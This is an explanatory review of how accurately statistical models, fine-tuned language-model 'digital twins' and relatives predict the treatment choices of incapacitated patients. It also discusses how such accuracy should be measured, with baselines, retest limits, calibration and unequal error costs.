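# How accurately models trained on a person's record can predict that person's judgments

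## What is a proxy prediction, and when is one needed?

A proxy prediction is an estimate of what a particular person would choose, made by someone else because that person cannot answer. Relatives and doctors have long made such estimates for patients. Since 2007, researchers in medical ethics have proposed helping them with statistical models and, more recently, with large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots. Most of the evidence on how accurate these predictions are, and most of the argument over their ethics, comes from decisions for patients who can no longer decide for themselves.

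*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) begins with such a patient, a 26-year-old woman called S. Lack of oxygen during a cardiac arrest has severely damaged her brain. Six months later, after hospital care and rehabilitation, she has barely improved, and her doctors diagnose a persistent vegetative state, in which a patient is awake at times but shows no awareness. Her family and doctors have to decide whether to continue the artificial nutrition and hydration she depends on or to stop and let her die. S left no advance directive, the document in which a capable person states future treatment choices or names someone to make them. Her husband and her parents strongly disagree about what she would have wanted.

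S may never have thought about feeding tubes. In that case, she had no opinion for her family to discover, and they are arguing about what she would choose if she could briefly understand her situation and speak.

### Incapacity and advance directives

S has lost what doctors call decision-making capacity. *Should Artificial Intelligence Augment Medical Decision Making?* (Lamanna and Byrne, 2018) gives a broadly accepted definition of capacity as the ability to understand the information that bears on a decision, appreciate its significance, reason about the benefits and drawbacks of the options, and communicate a choice. Doctors should assess capacity separately for each decision, since a patient may be able to make a simple choice but not a complicated one. S cannot make any decisions and probably never will, which makes her case clear but not typical. Many patients lose capacity temporarily,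 through delirium, a stroke or an injury.

Incapacity is common in hospitals. Lepping, Stanly and Turner (2015), in *Systematic review on the prevalence of lack of capacity*, pooled 58 studies and estimated that 34% of patients in medical settings and 45% in psychiatric settings lacked capacity to consent to treatment or admission. Sessums, Zembrzuska and Jackson (2011), in *Does this patient have medical decision-making capacity?*, excluded people with severe mental illness and estimated that 26% of medical inpatients lacked capacity, compared with 2.8% of healthy older people. The margins of error on the two estimates for medical patients overlap heavily, so a reasonable estimate is between a quarter and a third. Sessums and colleagues also found that clinicians recognized incapacity in only 42% of the patients who had it. Presumably many of the rest were making their own treatment decisions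 without anyone realizing they needed help.

The share is even higher among older patients facing serious decisions. ECRI's *Almost Half of Hospitalized Older Adults Require Help with Clinical Decision Making* (2014) reports a study of 1,083 patients aged 65 or over at two American hospitals, all with conditions requiring major medical decisions. Within 48 hours, 47.4% of them needed at least some involvement from a surrogate, a person (usually a relative) who makes medical decisions for a patient who cannot. The surrogate made every decision for 23.0% of the patients.

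Advance directives are meant to spare surrogates from guessing what a patient would want. The two main forms are a living will, which sets out the treatments a person would want or refuse, and a health care power of attorney, which names a decision maker. Most people have neither. Yadav and colleagues' *Approximately one in three US adults completes any type of advance directive* (2017) reviewed 150 studies covering 795,909 people and found that 36.7% had completed a directive of some kind. Only 29.3% had a living will, according to Penn Medicine's *Two out of three US adults have not completed an advance directive*, and 33.4% had named a decision maker. A decision maker named without instructions still has to guess. In the same review, 45.6% of people over 65 had a directive, compared with 31.6% of younger adults, as KFF Health News' *Many Still Sidestep End-Of-Life Care Planning, Study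 Finds* reports. S, at 26, was in the younger group. Rates can be far lower in other countries. *Determinants of advance-directive completion for end-of-life preparedness among older Korean adults* found that only 11.1% of the older people it covered had completed a directive.

A person who has an advance directive may still not have a usable one. In *Advance directives in German memory clinics*, 59% of patients had a directive but only 14% met the standard of informed consent. *To bill or not to bill*, a study of German nursing homes, cites a national survey in which the average directive was six years old. Most people had prepared theirs using only internet resources, and about a quarter had sought help from a lawyer or a doctor. Even a carefully written directive can be unclear when applied to a particular illness. For example, a sentence refusing "machines" once recovery is hopeless does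 not specify whether a feeding tube is a machine or whether a 2% chance counts as hope. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, concede that no directive, however detailed, will give clear instructions for every clinical situation.

Directives can still be useful. For patients with severe brain injuries like S's, *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments*, a research review, links written or spoken directives to quicker decisions and less distress among clinicians. It also links the absence of directives to delay and conflict.

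### The order of standards

Medical ethics has a widely accepted order for making such decisions. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) describes it, drawing on earlier work by the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock. If the patient has capacity, the patient decides. If not, the surrogate follows whatever the patient chose beforehand, in a directive or in conversations about future care. If the patient made no such choice, the surrogate uses substituted judgment, which means choosing what the patient would have chosen if able, based on the patient's values, past decisions and remarks on related subjects. The best interests standard comes last, for patients who never had capacity or whose values nobody knows. The surrogate then chooses what benefits the patient most, judged by what a reasonable person would prefer in the circumstances.

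Proxy predictions fall under substituted judgment. They rank below a directive partly because they are weaker evidence and partly because a person who writes a directive is making a choice. Much of the later ethical argument depends on this second reason.

So a prediction seems to be needed whenever a patient lacks capacity and left no applicable instruction. But Rid and Wendler (2014), in *Treatment Decision Making for Incapacitated Patients*, would consult a predictive model only when it is unclear both what the patient would want and which treatment best serves the patient's clinical interests. The practical case for this restriction is strong, although it departs from the order above, in which a likely refusal outranks a clear medical benefit. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, note that if one treatment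 were plainly best, doctors could default to it. Often none is, because the options trade length of life against its quality. In those cases, including the decision about feeding S, the choice depends on how the patient would weigh the two.

Laws in most American states rank a patient's relatives to determine who decides for the patient. Such a ranking could settle the dispute between S's husband and her parents, but the person chosen would still have to work out what S wanted. In tests with hypothetical cases, surrogates predict the patient's choice incorrectly about a third of the time.

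### Four designs for a predictor

In 2007, Shalowitz and colleagues proposed a remedy called the "population-based treatment indicator". They imagine a 70-year-old Native American man with a PhD and severe Alzheimer's disease who develops pneumonia. His doctor types his circumstances and characteristics into a computer, which looks up what similar people say they would want. If 90% of highly educated Native American men over 50 would refuse antibiotics in that condition, the doctor has strong evidence that this man would refuse them too.

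Nobody had collected such detailed data, so Shalowitz and colleagues tested a much cruder version. Opinion research suggested that most Americans regard a permanent inability to reason, remember or communicate as no better than death. In one national survey, 75% of 1,311 adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. Other data suggested that many people want life-saving treatment if it offers even a 1% chance of a state they find acceptable. Based on these findings, the rule predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of regaining the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and that the patient refuses it otherwise. Applying the rule to S requires her doctors' estimate of that chance but no other information about her. It still matched patients' stated choices about as often as their surrogates did.

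Rid and Wendler's patient preference predictor (PPP) was a plan for gathering the missing data. A representative sample of adults would answer 110 to 130 questions. About 83 of these concern the respondent, and they go well beyond demography: alongside age, income and education they cover mood, social support, religion, attitudes to death, valued activities and experience of caring for the sick. Respondents would then consider 10 to 20 scenarios and say whether they would want treatment and how strongly. Each scenario combines five elements:

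- how impaired the patient's mind already is
- how burdensome and risky the treatment is
- what condition the patient might end up in
- how likely that outcome is
- how long it would last

A statistical model would estimate how each personal characteristic changes the likelihood of wanting treatment in each type of situation. For a new patient, such as a 57-year-old college-educated woman who is unconscious after a head injury and has less than a 1% chance of recovering her faculties, the model would use her characteristics to estimate the probability that she would want to be treated.

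The patient cannot supply those characteristics, however, so someone else must. Rid and Wendler acknowledge that relatives will know her age but perhaps not how much she feared suffering at the end of life, and that they may project their own religious attitudes onto her. A more detailed questionnaire therefore makes the PPP depend more on the surrogates whose guesses it is meant to improve.

Lamanna and Byrne's "autonomy algorithm" would replace the survey with existing data from electronic health records and social media. Suppose brain cancer has taken away a patient's speech, and a risky operation might restore it. A machine-learning program would analyze the records of patients who faced a similarly risky operation but could still state their decision because their tumours were elsewhere in the brain. It would look for anything in their histories that correlated with consent, including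 patterns no researcher had thought to check, and estimate the probability that this patient would consent. Social media activity could improve the estimate. For example, if people who "like" a right-to-die organization tend to prefer comfort-focused care, a patient's "like" raises the probability that she prefers it too.

Unlike the PPP, this design learns from real decisions, which is attractive but risky because other people can influence those decisions. Lamanna and Byrne point to research on prostate cancer in which the strongest predictor of a man's treatment was the specialty of the doctor he saw. Patients of urologists tended to choose surgery, while patients of radiation oncologists tended to choose radiotherapy. An algorithm trained on such records would treat the doctor's influence as the patient's preference. The proposal also requires machine-readable health records for the whole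 population.

All three designs rely on other people to predict S's judgments. The personalized patient preference predictor (P4), which Earp and colleagues proposed in 2024, would instead use a large language model fine-tuned on text that S wrote or that describes her. Training a language model means repeatedly adjusting its numerical weights so that it assigns higher probability to the words that actually come next in a huge body of text. Fine-tuning continues that training on a much smaller body of text, in this case S's. The model keeps its general command of language, but its output becomes more like S's in vocabulary, habits of argument and, if the proposal works, values. Earp and colleagues describe fine-tuning as retraining the last few layers of the network, but engineers also adjust weights throughout the network or add a small set of new ones.

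They call the result a "digital psychological twin". The usual term is now "digital twin", which means a language model given data about one real person and asked to answer as that person would. A developer can make one by fine-tuning a model or by including the person's record (the writings, answers, medical notes and past choices available to the model) in the prompt with the question, which leaves the model's weights unchanged.

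Earp and colleagues list five kinds of input for a P4:

1. The person's own writing, such as emails, blog posts and social media posts, perhaps with transcribed conversations with doctors and treatment decisions from health records.
2. Answers the person gave, while capable, to questions about hypothetical treatments.
3. Choice experiments, possibly in the form of a game on a phone, in which the person picks between options that set one value against another.
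4. Answers from relatives and friends about what the person would want, most likely collected after the loss of capacity.
5. Any of the above, added to a base model that has already learned from population data of the kind the PPP would use.

The questionnaire and the choice experiments would give the most direct evidence, but they require a healthy person to prepare for incapacity, and most people fail to do that with advance directives. It is too late for S to do so, so her P4 would have to draw on whatever she happened to write by age 26, on population data, and on the testimony of her husband and parents, who contradict each other.

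Developers can give some material, such as a medical questionnaire, more weight than other material, such as a shopping history, by training the model on it more times. But fine-tuning trains the model to predict S's text, so unless that text contains medical choices, the process doesn't check whether the model predicts those choices correctly. Earp and colleagues cite as precedents models fine-tuned on the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett and of three of the proposal's own authors, but those models imitated style and argument. They also warn that a language model can produce confident-sounding answers whether or not the confidence is justified, so a P4 would need a separate way to state its confidence, whereas a PPP already produces a probability as part of its prediction. By April 2026 they had not finished a prototype, although another group had built and tested a similar system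 using somewhat different methods.

### A choice, its reasons and the way of deciding

Each of these designs aims first to predict whether S would accept or refuse the feeding tube. If a PPP gives a 90% probability of refusal, that means about nine in ten people like S would refuse. It doesn't measure how much S would mind being overruled. Rid and Wendler's survey therefore asks how strong each preference is, and Earp and colleagues want the P4 to estimate both how strongly patients hold a preference and how certain they are of it.

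A proxy might also try to predict why S would choose as she would. Earp and colleagues suggest that perhaps the most important advance would be a P4 that could cite the reasons for its predictions, meaning at least the statements or behaviour behind them. Those would be reasons to believe the prediction, and they could differ from S's reasons for her choice. Suppose an email about her grandmother's last months makes it likely that S would refuse the tube. She might dread being dependent, or she might want to spare her husband years of visits. A model that predicted the right choice but the wrong reason could be wrong about her choice if circumstances changed, for instance if her husband remarried and her parents took over her care. Many patients also find it hard to explain their own preferences when a doctor asks.

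Another question is how S would want the decision made, and by whom. Earp and colleagues call this a second-order preference and hope that a P4 could predict it too. For example, S could have wanted the tube withdrawn but also wanted her husband to decide, even at some risk that he would keep it in. Averages offer little guidance on such preferences. *Patients' priorities for treatment decision making during periods of incapacity* (Rid, Wesley and colleagues, 2014) found that no single goal for how others decide on a patient's behalf was most important to a clear majority of patients, and concluded that clinicians should ask patients and write down their answers.

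## How should the accuracy of a prediction about one person be measured?

A prediction that S would refuse the feeding tube is either right or wrong, but nobody will ever be able to check it because S can no longer answer. Accuracy is how often a method is right across many cases, so researchers estimate it by testing the method on people who can still answer for themselves. They ask these people a set of questions, hide the answers from the predictor and count how many it reproduces. The share of exact matches is called the raw agreement.

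Raw agreement depends heavily on the choice of questions. In the national survey about permanent coma, a rule that predicted refusal for everyone would have matched 75% of the adults without using any information about them. A model's score of 75% on this question is therefore no evidence that it has learned anything about individuals. The same score would be impressive on a question with five equally popular answers.

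### Baselines and a worked example

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024, revised 2026), Park, Zou and colleagues had a language model answer 150 survey questions as each of 1,052 American adults would. They report all the figures needed to judge a raw accuracy score.

Random guessing matched 35% of the participants' answers. This chance level is below 50% because many questions had more than two options. Predicting the most common answer to each question for everyone, called the modal baseline, matched 59.3%. The best simulation that relied on prompting alone, with each person's interview and survey answers in the prompt, matched 72.8%. When the participants took the same survey again two weeks later, they repeated 79.5% of their answers, which is the retest agreement.

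Normalized accuracy is the model's raw agreement divided by the retest agreement, here 72.8 / 79.5, or 91.6%. The division adjusts for people's inconsistency, since a model shouldn't have to match their answers better than they do themselves on a retest (although the adjustment is not exact, as the next part shows). But it also makes weak predictions look strong. The modal baseline, which ignores the individual, has a normalized accuracy of 74.6%. A more informative scale runs from the modal baseline to the retest agreement. The simulation covers 13.5 of the 20.2 points between them, or about 67%.

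| Predictor | Raw agreement | Normalized accuracy | Share of the gap between modal baseline and retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% | 44.0% | below zero |
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 74.6% | 0% |
| Simulation from demographic facts only | 60.4% | 76.0% | 5% |
| Simulation from interview and surveys | 72.8% | 91.6% | 67% |
| Participants themselves, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

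The row for demographic facts (age, gender, race, ideology and party) shows how much the choice of scale matters. A model given only these facts barely improves on giving everyone the same answers, even though its normalized accuracy is 76%.

Another common correction is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two sets of answers agree as often as expected by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. On questions about facts and behaviour, the demographic simulation had a raw agreement of 65% and a kappa of 0.08.

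A modal baseline requires other people's answers to the same question. Park and colleagues checked whether a public survey could supply them. On the 132 questions they could compare, the most common answer in the 2022 General Social Survey matched 56.3% of their participants' answers, while the most common answer in their own sample matched 57.2%. For medical choices, a PPP is in effect a modal baseline restricted to people like the patient. A P4 would have to beat the PPP, not just the overall majority, to show that a patient's own writings improve the prediction.

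### Why retest agreement is not a ceiling

It is tempting to read a normalized accuracy of 100% as perfection, but a model could in principle exceed it. Suppose a person has a settled answer to a yes/no question and gives it with probability *q* each time, independently. The rest of the time the person slips, through inattention or a passing mood, and gives the other answer. Two answers agree if both are settled answers or both are slips, so the retest agreement *r* is

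*r* = *q*² + (1 − *q*)²

Solving for *q*, on the assumption that people give their settled answer at least half the time, gives

*q* = (1 + √(2*r* − 1)) / 2

A retest agreement of 79.5% implies that *q* is about 0.88, so a model that always produced the settled answer would match about 88% of the answers people actually gave. Its normalized accuracy would be about 111%, because a retest compares two noisy answers, while a test of this model compares a noisy answer with a steady one. Real simulations are nearly that steady. When Park and colleagues ran their simulation twice for 200 participants, it repeated 95% of its answers.

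The 88% is an illustration, since many of the 150 questions had more than two options. On the 52 yes/no questions, the retest agreement was 88.4% (close to the previous figure by coincidence), which implies a *q* of about 0.94. The simulation scored 83.8% on those questions, less than five points below the retest agreement but about ten points below what a model that always gave the person's settled answer could have scored.

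The calculation also assumes that people are equally consistent on every question. If they instead had firm views on 59% of the questions and tossed a coin on the other 41%, they would still repeat 79.5% of their answers. But no model could predict the coin tosses, so the best possible score would also be 79.5%. If people's two answers are independent, the true limit lies between these two cases. It could be even lower if people remember their first answers and repeat their mistakes, which would raise retest agreement without making anyone easier to predict. Park and colleagues suspect that memory had some effect, because their participants were more consistent than published reliability estimates would suggest on 108 of 131 matching questions.

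Noise is likely to be a particular problem for the choice experiments that Earp and colleagues want to use as input for a P4. These resemble conjoint survey questions, in which people choose between options that differ in several features. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues, in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, repeated eight prominent studies of this type and found that much of the variation in answers was effectively random. A P4 trained on such choices would learn partly from random errors, and a test that used such choices to score its predictions would count some correct ones as wrong.

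### Near misses on a scale

Many studies ask for ratings, where missing by one point is better than missing by five. A common way to score these predictions is to divide the average error by the range of the scale and subtract the result from one. If someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the model predicts 6, the error is one point out of a possible six, so the score is 0.833, whereas an exact-match score would be zero.

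This formula gives high scores to almost any set of predictions. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, compared digital twins' answers in new studies with those of the people they were meant to imitate. Each twin had its person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions, and the twins scored 0.748 on average. Random answers scored 0.629, and the same language model scored 0.734 with no information about the person. With 14 demographic facts it scored 0.746, and the difference between that and the full twins' score could easily be chance. The model could therefore get almost all of the twins' score without any information about the person, but readers couldn't tell this from "75% accuracy" alone.

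This formula can give a high score to a predictor that stays near the middle of the scale, because it divides the error by the scale's full range, and such a predictor never makes an error that large. If people's answers were spread evenly along a continuous scale, always choosing the midpoint would score 75%. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, use the same formula for twins built from a long-running German household survey, so their best figure of 78.8% should be read with the same caution. It should also not be compared with the 72.8% in the worked example, which counts exact matches only.

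Average error can also hide which people a model predicts badly. In Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues' *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), language models read social media users' posts and then filled in a personality questionnaire on their behalf. Reading the posts did not consistently make the models' answers more accurate than either the answers they gave without posts or values drawn from the general population. The models did better for people with middling personality scores, and often predicted scores close to the centre for people at the extremes. These people most need a personal prediction, because a population average is already fairly accurate for typical people.

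*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) checks for this pull towards the middle by plotting the prediction error against each person's real answer. A downward slope means that the model overestimates low scorers and underestimates high scorers. Some slope is unavoidable when the real answers contain noise, so the slope is most useful for comparing models tested on the same answers.

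### Correlation across people and across questions

A correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship. Studies of digital twins calculate it in two ways that are easy to confuse. Researchers can take one question and check whether the people with higher answers also have twins with higher answers, or take one person and check whether the twin's answers are higher on the questions where that person's are higher.

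A correlation calculated within one person is often high for reasons unrelated to that person. Park and colleagues' participants played five economic games for real money, such as deciding how much of $5 to give to a stranger. Within each person, the choices of a simulation based only on demographic facts had a correlation of 0.56 with the real choices. But people in general give more in some games than in others, and a model can learn that pattern without any information about the individual. Across people within each game, the correlation was only 0.04. The simulation built from interviews and surveys did worse within each person (0.45) but better across people (0.11), still far below the participants' own retest correlation of 0.44.

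For a proxy, the correlation across people is usually the better test. Nearly everyone would accept antibiotics more readily than a ventilator, so a model's putting S's treatments in that order is little evidence that it can predict what S in particular would choose. Her doctors need to know whether she is one of the people who would refuse the ventilator. Peng and colleagues found an average correlation across people of about 0.20 for the full twins and 0.145 for twins with demographic facts only.

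The extra 500 answers improved the ranking of people even though they hardly changed the average error. To show how this can happen, Peng and colleagues give the example of two people of similar background who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins with only demographic facts might answer 3 for both, missing each by one point. Full twins might answer 3 and 5, which are also off by one point each but put the two people in the right order. If a researcher wants to know who feels less in control, the full twins are clearly better. A proxy usually needs to get each person's actual rating right as well. If the scale had measured willingness to accept a treatment, with 5 or more counting as consent, the second full twin would have consented for someone whose own answer of 4 meant no.

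Correlations have one advantage over raw agreement, a standard correction for noise. Spearman's correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two sides' reliabilities, where a side's reliability is the correlation between its answers and its answers when asked again. On questions with ordered answers, the interview-and-survey simulation in Park and colleagues' study had a correlation of 0.64 with the participants, whose own retest correlation was 0.76. Because the simulation was almost perfectly repeatable, the correction divides by approximately the square root of 0.76, which gives 0.74. Dividing by 0.76 itself, as normalized accuracy does, would give 0.84 and correct for the participants' noise twice.

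### Stating a probability

Doctors deciding about S would want to know whether a predicted refusal is 55% likely or 95% likely. Raw agreement treats the two as the same prediction. The Brier score measures how good the probabilities are by averaging the squared difference between each probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. If a model gives a 90% probability of refusal and the patient refuses, the score is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. If the patient accepts, it is 0.81. Lower scores are better, and a model that always gives a probability of 50% scores 0.25.

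Exaggerated confidence makes the expected score worse. Suppose that 70% of patients in some situation would refuse. A model that assigns each patient a 70% probability of refusing will average 0.21, while one that assigns 100% will average 0.30, although both predict refusal every time and so have the same raw agreement.

A model is calibrated if events happen as often as it predicts, so about 70% of patients given a 70% probability of refusing a treatment would refuse it. A proxy needs to be calibrated, but calibration doesn't show that it can distinguish one person's judgments from another's. If 75% of patients would refuse life support in a coma, a model that gave every patient a 75% probability of refusing would be perfectly calibrated. A proxy also needs to give higher probabilities to the patients who are more likely to refuse, which forecasters call resolution.

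Park and colleagues measured both calibration and predictive skill for simulations of 200 participants. All the simulations they tested this way were well calibrated, and the one that used only demographic facts was the best calibrated. They measured skill with a Brier skill score, which is the proportion by which a model improves on using each answer's frequency in the sample as its predicted probability. The score was 0.28 for the interview-and-survey simulation and 0.03 for the demographic one, whose probabilities were close to those frequencies.

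### What counts as the right answer?

All these measures treat the person's recorded answer as the truth, but even in a survey, the accuracy score depends on which answer researchers record. The interview-and-survey simulation matched 72.8% of the answers from the participants' first session and 70.7% of those from the second. Its prompt contained other answers from the first session, so some of its accuracy may have come from how people felt that day. A proxy has to predict a later choice, so the lower figure is more relevant.

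A more basic problem with medical predictions is that nobody can observe the choice that substituted judgment tries to predict. Researchers usually study a hypothetical choice instead, by describing a coma or a stroke to someone who is well enough to answer and asking which treatments that person would want. That person faces no consequences for the answer and may never have thought about the subject, and the answer depends on what the description includes. A patient who is actually ill may be frightened, may have grown used to a disability, or may have a daughter at the bedside.

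Suppose a model matches a person's answers to hypothetical yes/no questions 80% of the time, and those answers match the person's real choices 80% of the time. If the two kinds of mismatch are independent, the model will match the real choices 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. A study that compared the model only with the hypothetical answers would report 80%.

The economic games offer some evidence that accuracy in predicting stated answers may not carry over to choices with consequences. In Park and colleagues' study, interviews and surveys greatly improved predictions of what people said, but no prompted simulation predicted the size of people's choices with money at stake better than the sample average did. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal what people think of themselves without showing how they act under real incentives. That is plausible, but the games also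 covered different subjects from the survey. When a language model checked the interviews for any basis for inferring a person's choice, it found one in only 5.5% of cases. The simulations may have failed because they lacked relevant information, whether or not the stakes were real.

Real treatment decisions are also an imperfect standard, because a doctor can influence them, as in Lamanna and Byrne's prostate cancer example. Researchers might design a better test by recruiting people in the early stages of an illness, recording their answers to hypothetical questions, and comparing a model's predictions with the decisions these people later make while they still have capacity. This test would still leave out patients like S, who lost capacity without warning.

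### Errors with unequal costs

Raw agreement and the Brier score both give the same weight to treating a patient who would have refused and letting a patient die who would have wanted to live. If the second mistake is nine times as bad as the first, treating is the better choice whenever the chance that the patient wants treatment is above 10%, because at exactly 10% the two choices have equal expected harm. For S, a 90% probability of refusal would be right at this threshold, so a small error in calibration could change the decision.

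The nine-to-one ratio is only an example. One reason to set the ratio high is that an unwanted treatment, unlike a death, usually leaves time to reconsider. But tube feeding could keep S alive for years in a condition that, according to opinion research, most Americans consider no better than death. The right ratio may also differ between patients, so a proxy might have to predict it too.

Which of two methods ranks higher can depend on how much worse an unwanted death is judged to be than an unwanted treatment. For example, if 75 of 100 patients in permanent comas would refuse life support and 25 would want it, predicting refusal for everyone is right 75% of the time and causes 25 unwanted deaths. Predicting acceptance for everyone is right 25% of the time and causes 75 unwanted treatments. If an unwanted death counts as nine times as bad as an unwanted treatment, the more accurate method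 does three times as much harm (225 against 75). If it counts as twice as bad, the more accurate method does less harm (50 against 75). A study of a medical predictor therefore has to report separately how often the predictor is wrong about patients who want treatment and about patients who would refuse it.

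## How well do relatives and doctors predict a patient's choices?

Relatives correctly predict a patient's treatment choices about two thirds of the time. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a systematic review by Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, analyzed 16 studies covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Each study asked patients whether they would want treatments such as a ventilator or resuscitation in hypothetical situations, and separately asked surrogates to guess the patients' answers. Across 19,526 pairs of answers, the surrogates were right 68% of the time. In one scenario, a stroke has left the patient in a coma and dependent on a breathing machine for months. Shalowitz and colleagues noted a year later that more than 90% of the 151 scenarios involved a treatment needed to save or sustain life.

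Surrogates whom the patients had chosen predicted the patients' choices no more accurately than next of kin did.

The 68% is an average, so *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) is wrong to cite the review for the claim that accuracy rarely exceeds 68%. Accuracy varies widely between situations. When Frey, Hertwig and Herzog tested Swiss families (*Surrogate Decision Making*, 2014), accuracy averaged 85% in scenarios where most people wanted treatment and 60% where opinion was divided.

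There is less evidence about doctors. Frey and colleagues cite a 1988 study by Uhlmann, Pearlman and Cain in which doctors were right 65% of the time, but they warn against comparing this figure closely with those from other studies, because the scenarios differed. The gap of three percentage points between relatives and doctors is too small to show that relatives predict better. If doctors predict almost as well as people who have known the patient for decades, much of the relatives' accuracy probably comes from knowing what most people want.

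### What Swiss couples knew about each other

*I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) compared the predictions of 667 people aged 50 or over in Switzerland with their partners' own answers. Eleven general questions asked them to rate, on a four-point scale, how important things such as avoiding pain or choosing where to die would be to the partner in the last six months of life. Three more asked about medical treatment. The share of correct answers ranged from 35% to 81% depending on the question. On average, respondents predicted the partner's exact rating on 5.1 of the 11 general questions, and whether the partner rated the item as important or unimportant on 8.6. They did worst on choosing where to die, where 41.8% wrongly predicted whether it was important to the partner.

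About 84% of them said they knew their partner's general wishes for the end of life "rather" or "very" well, and about 82% said the same about medical treatment. People who said they knew their partner's general wishes very well got 0.66 more of the 11 questions right than those who said they knew them poorly. That difference is small, so a doctor should not treat "I know exactly what she'd want" as strong evidence that the partner is right.

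The highest score in the study, 81.3%, was below the roughly 95% that always predicting the most common answer would have achieved. The question was about forgoing life-prolonging treatment after an accident, stroke or heart attack, when doctors think the patient is unlikely to regain capacity, and 94.6% of respondents wanted to forgo it. Part of the shortfall came from the roughly 10% of predictors who said they had no idea, but those who gave an answer were still right only about 91% of the time.

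The other two medical questions divided people more evenly. In their current health, 63.3% would want resuscitation if their heart or breathing stopped, and 59.1% would accept reduced awareness to relieve unbearable symptoms. The published averages imply that, on these two questions, respondents who gave an answer were right about 65% of the time, while always guessing the more common choice would have been right about 61% of the time. Decades of living together therefore seem to have improved accuracy by only a few percentage points. The real improvement may be smaller, because Meier and colleagues suspect that some couples filled in the questionnaire together.

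### Predictions about dementia

*Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 34 articles, 26 of which examined how well surrogates knew the patient's preferences or values. Among the studies that reported a percentage, the median accuracy was 71%, and the middle half fell between 64% and 75%. The median is close to the 2006 average, even though dementia gives families more warning than a cardiac arrest does.

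Individual results vary much more. In a Canadian study of 235 pairs, surrogates were right 71% of the time about severe dementia but 36% of the time about a stroke. In a British study of 60 pairs, surrogates averaged 39%. A surrogate who scored that low on yes/no questions could do better by reversing every answer, so differences in questions and scoring probably explain part of the gap between studies.

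Many of these studies asked healthy people to imagine having dementia. Predictions may be worse when the patient really is impaired. A 2010 study found that caregivers correctly predicted older people's preferences about residential care 79.5% of the time when the older person had no cognitive impairment and 62.5% when the person had some. Caregivers also tend to underestimate how strongly people with dementia hold their values. In one study of 267 patient-caregiver pairs, caregivers rated 16 of 24 values as less important than the patients did.

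### Where the errors come from

When asked what a patient would want, a surrogate may instead say what they would want themselves. Psychologists call this projection, and Marks and Arkes (2008) devised a measure of it for seriously ill patients and their surrogates. In several earlier studies, including one by Fagerlin and colleagues (2001), surrogates' own preferences explained more of the variation in their predictions than the patients' preferences did.

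Projection can be a reasonable strategy. If a husband and wife agree on 70% of treatment questions, a wife who gives her own answers will predict his correctly 70% of the time, slightly more often than the average surrogate. On the Swiss question about life-prolonging treatment, two respondents picked at random would agree about 90% of the time, so people could have beaten their actual score by giving their own answers. Projection fails when the patient's views differ from the surrogate's, which is when the patient most needs a surrogate who recognizes that difference.

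Surrogates also tend to choose treatment when they are unsure. The families tested by Frey and colleagues were right 85% of the time in scenarios where most patients wanted treatment, but 70% of the time where most refused it. A signal detection analysis confirmed this bias by separating it from the families' ability to tell which patients wanted treatment. The bias may be partly deliberate, if relatives consider an unwanted death a worse mistake than unwanted treatment.

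Surrogates do not always err towards overtreatment. *Surrogate Preferences on the Physician Orders for Life-Sustaining Treatment Form* (2019) examined real forms that turn treatment choices into medical orders and found that surrogates tended to limit life-sustaining treatment. The study adjusted for differences between patients, but patients who need a surrogate are often sicker in ways that are hard to adjust for, so this may not show any bias. One of the dementia studies, from 2010, found that among surrogates who had done little advance planning with the patient, Black surrogates erred towards too little treatment and White surrogates towards too much. Correcting every prediction for overtreatment would therefore make some families' predictions worse.

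Attitudes to risk are another source of error. In *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2020) asked 12 couples to consider a burdensome treatment without which the patient would die. The chance of full recovery fell in steps from 90% to 10%, and at each step participants said whether they would accept the treatment for themselves and for their partner. On average, the lowest chance of recovery they accepted was about nine percentage points lower for their partner than for themselves. In interviews, they said they wanted to give their partner a better chance of living.

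The couples' decisions for each other were also less accurate when a failed treatment would leave the partner bedbound or unaware than when it would lead to death. The sample was very small, but the couples accepted treatment more readily for each other than for themselves. This fits earlier experiments in which people chose more cautiously for others than for themselves, while predicting that the others' preferences were similar to their own. A surrogate can therefore correctly predict what a patient would choose and still make a different choice for them.

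Some of the measured error may therefore come from surrogates considering what would be good for the patient rather than predicting what the patient would choose. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on their preferences. It also cites an earlier review in which relatives predicted better when researchers specifically told them to use substituted judgment.

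### Does talking beforehand help?

The 2006 review found no improvement in accuracy when patients had discussed their wishes with their relatives beforehand, and a randomized trial found none either. The trial, *Advance directives as acts of communication* (Ditto, Danks and colleagues, 2001), studied 401 patients aged 65 or over and the surrogates they had chosen. Some surrogates made their predictions unaided. Others first read a directive the patient had completed, either about specific scenarios or about general values, and half of these also discussed it with the patient. None of the four combinations of directive and discussion made predictions more accurate. Among pairs in which the patient had no earlier directive, the discussions made people feel that the surrogate understood the patient better, which is worrying if accuracy stays the same.

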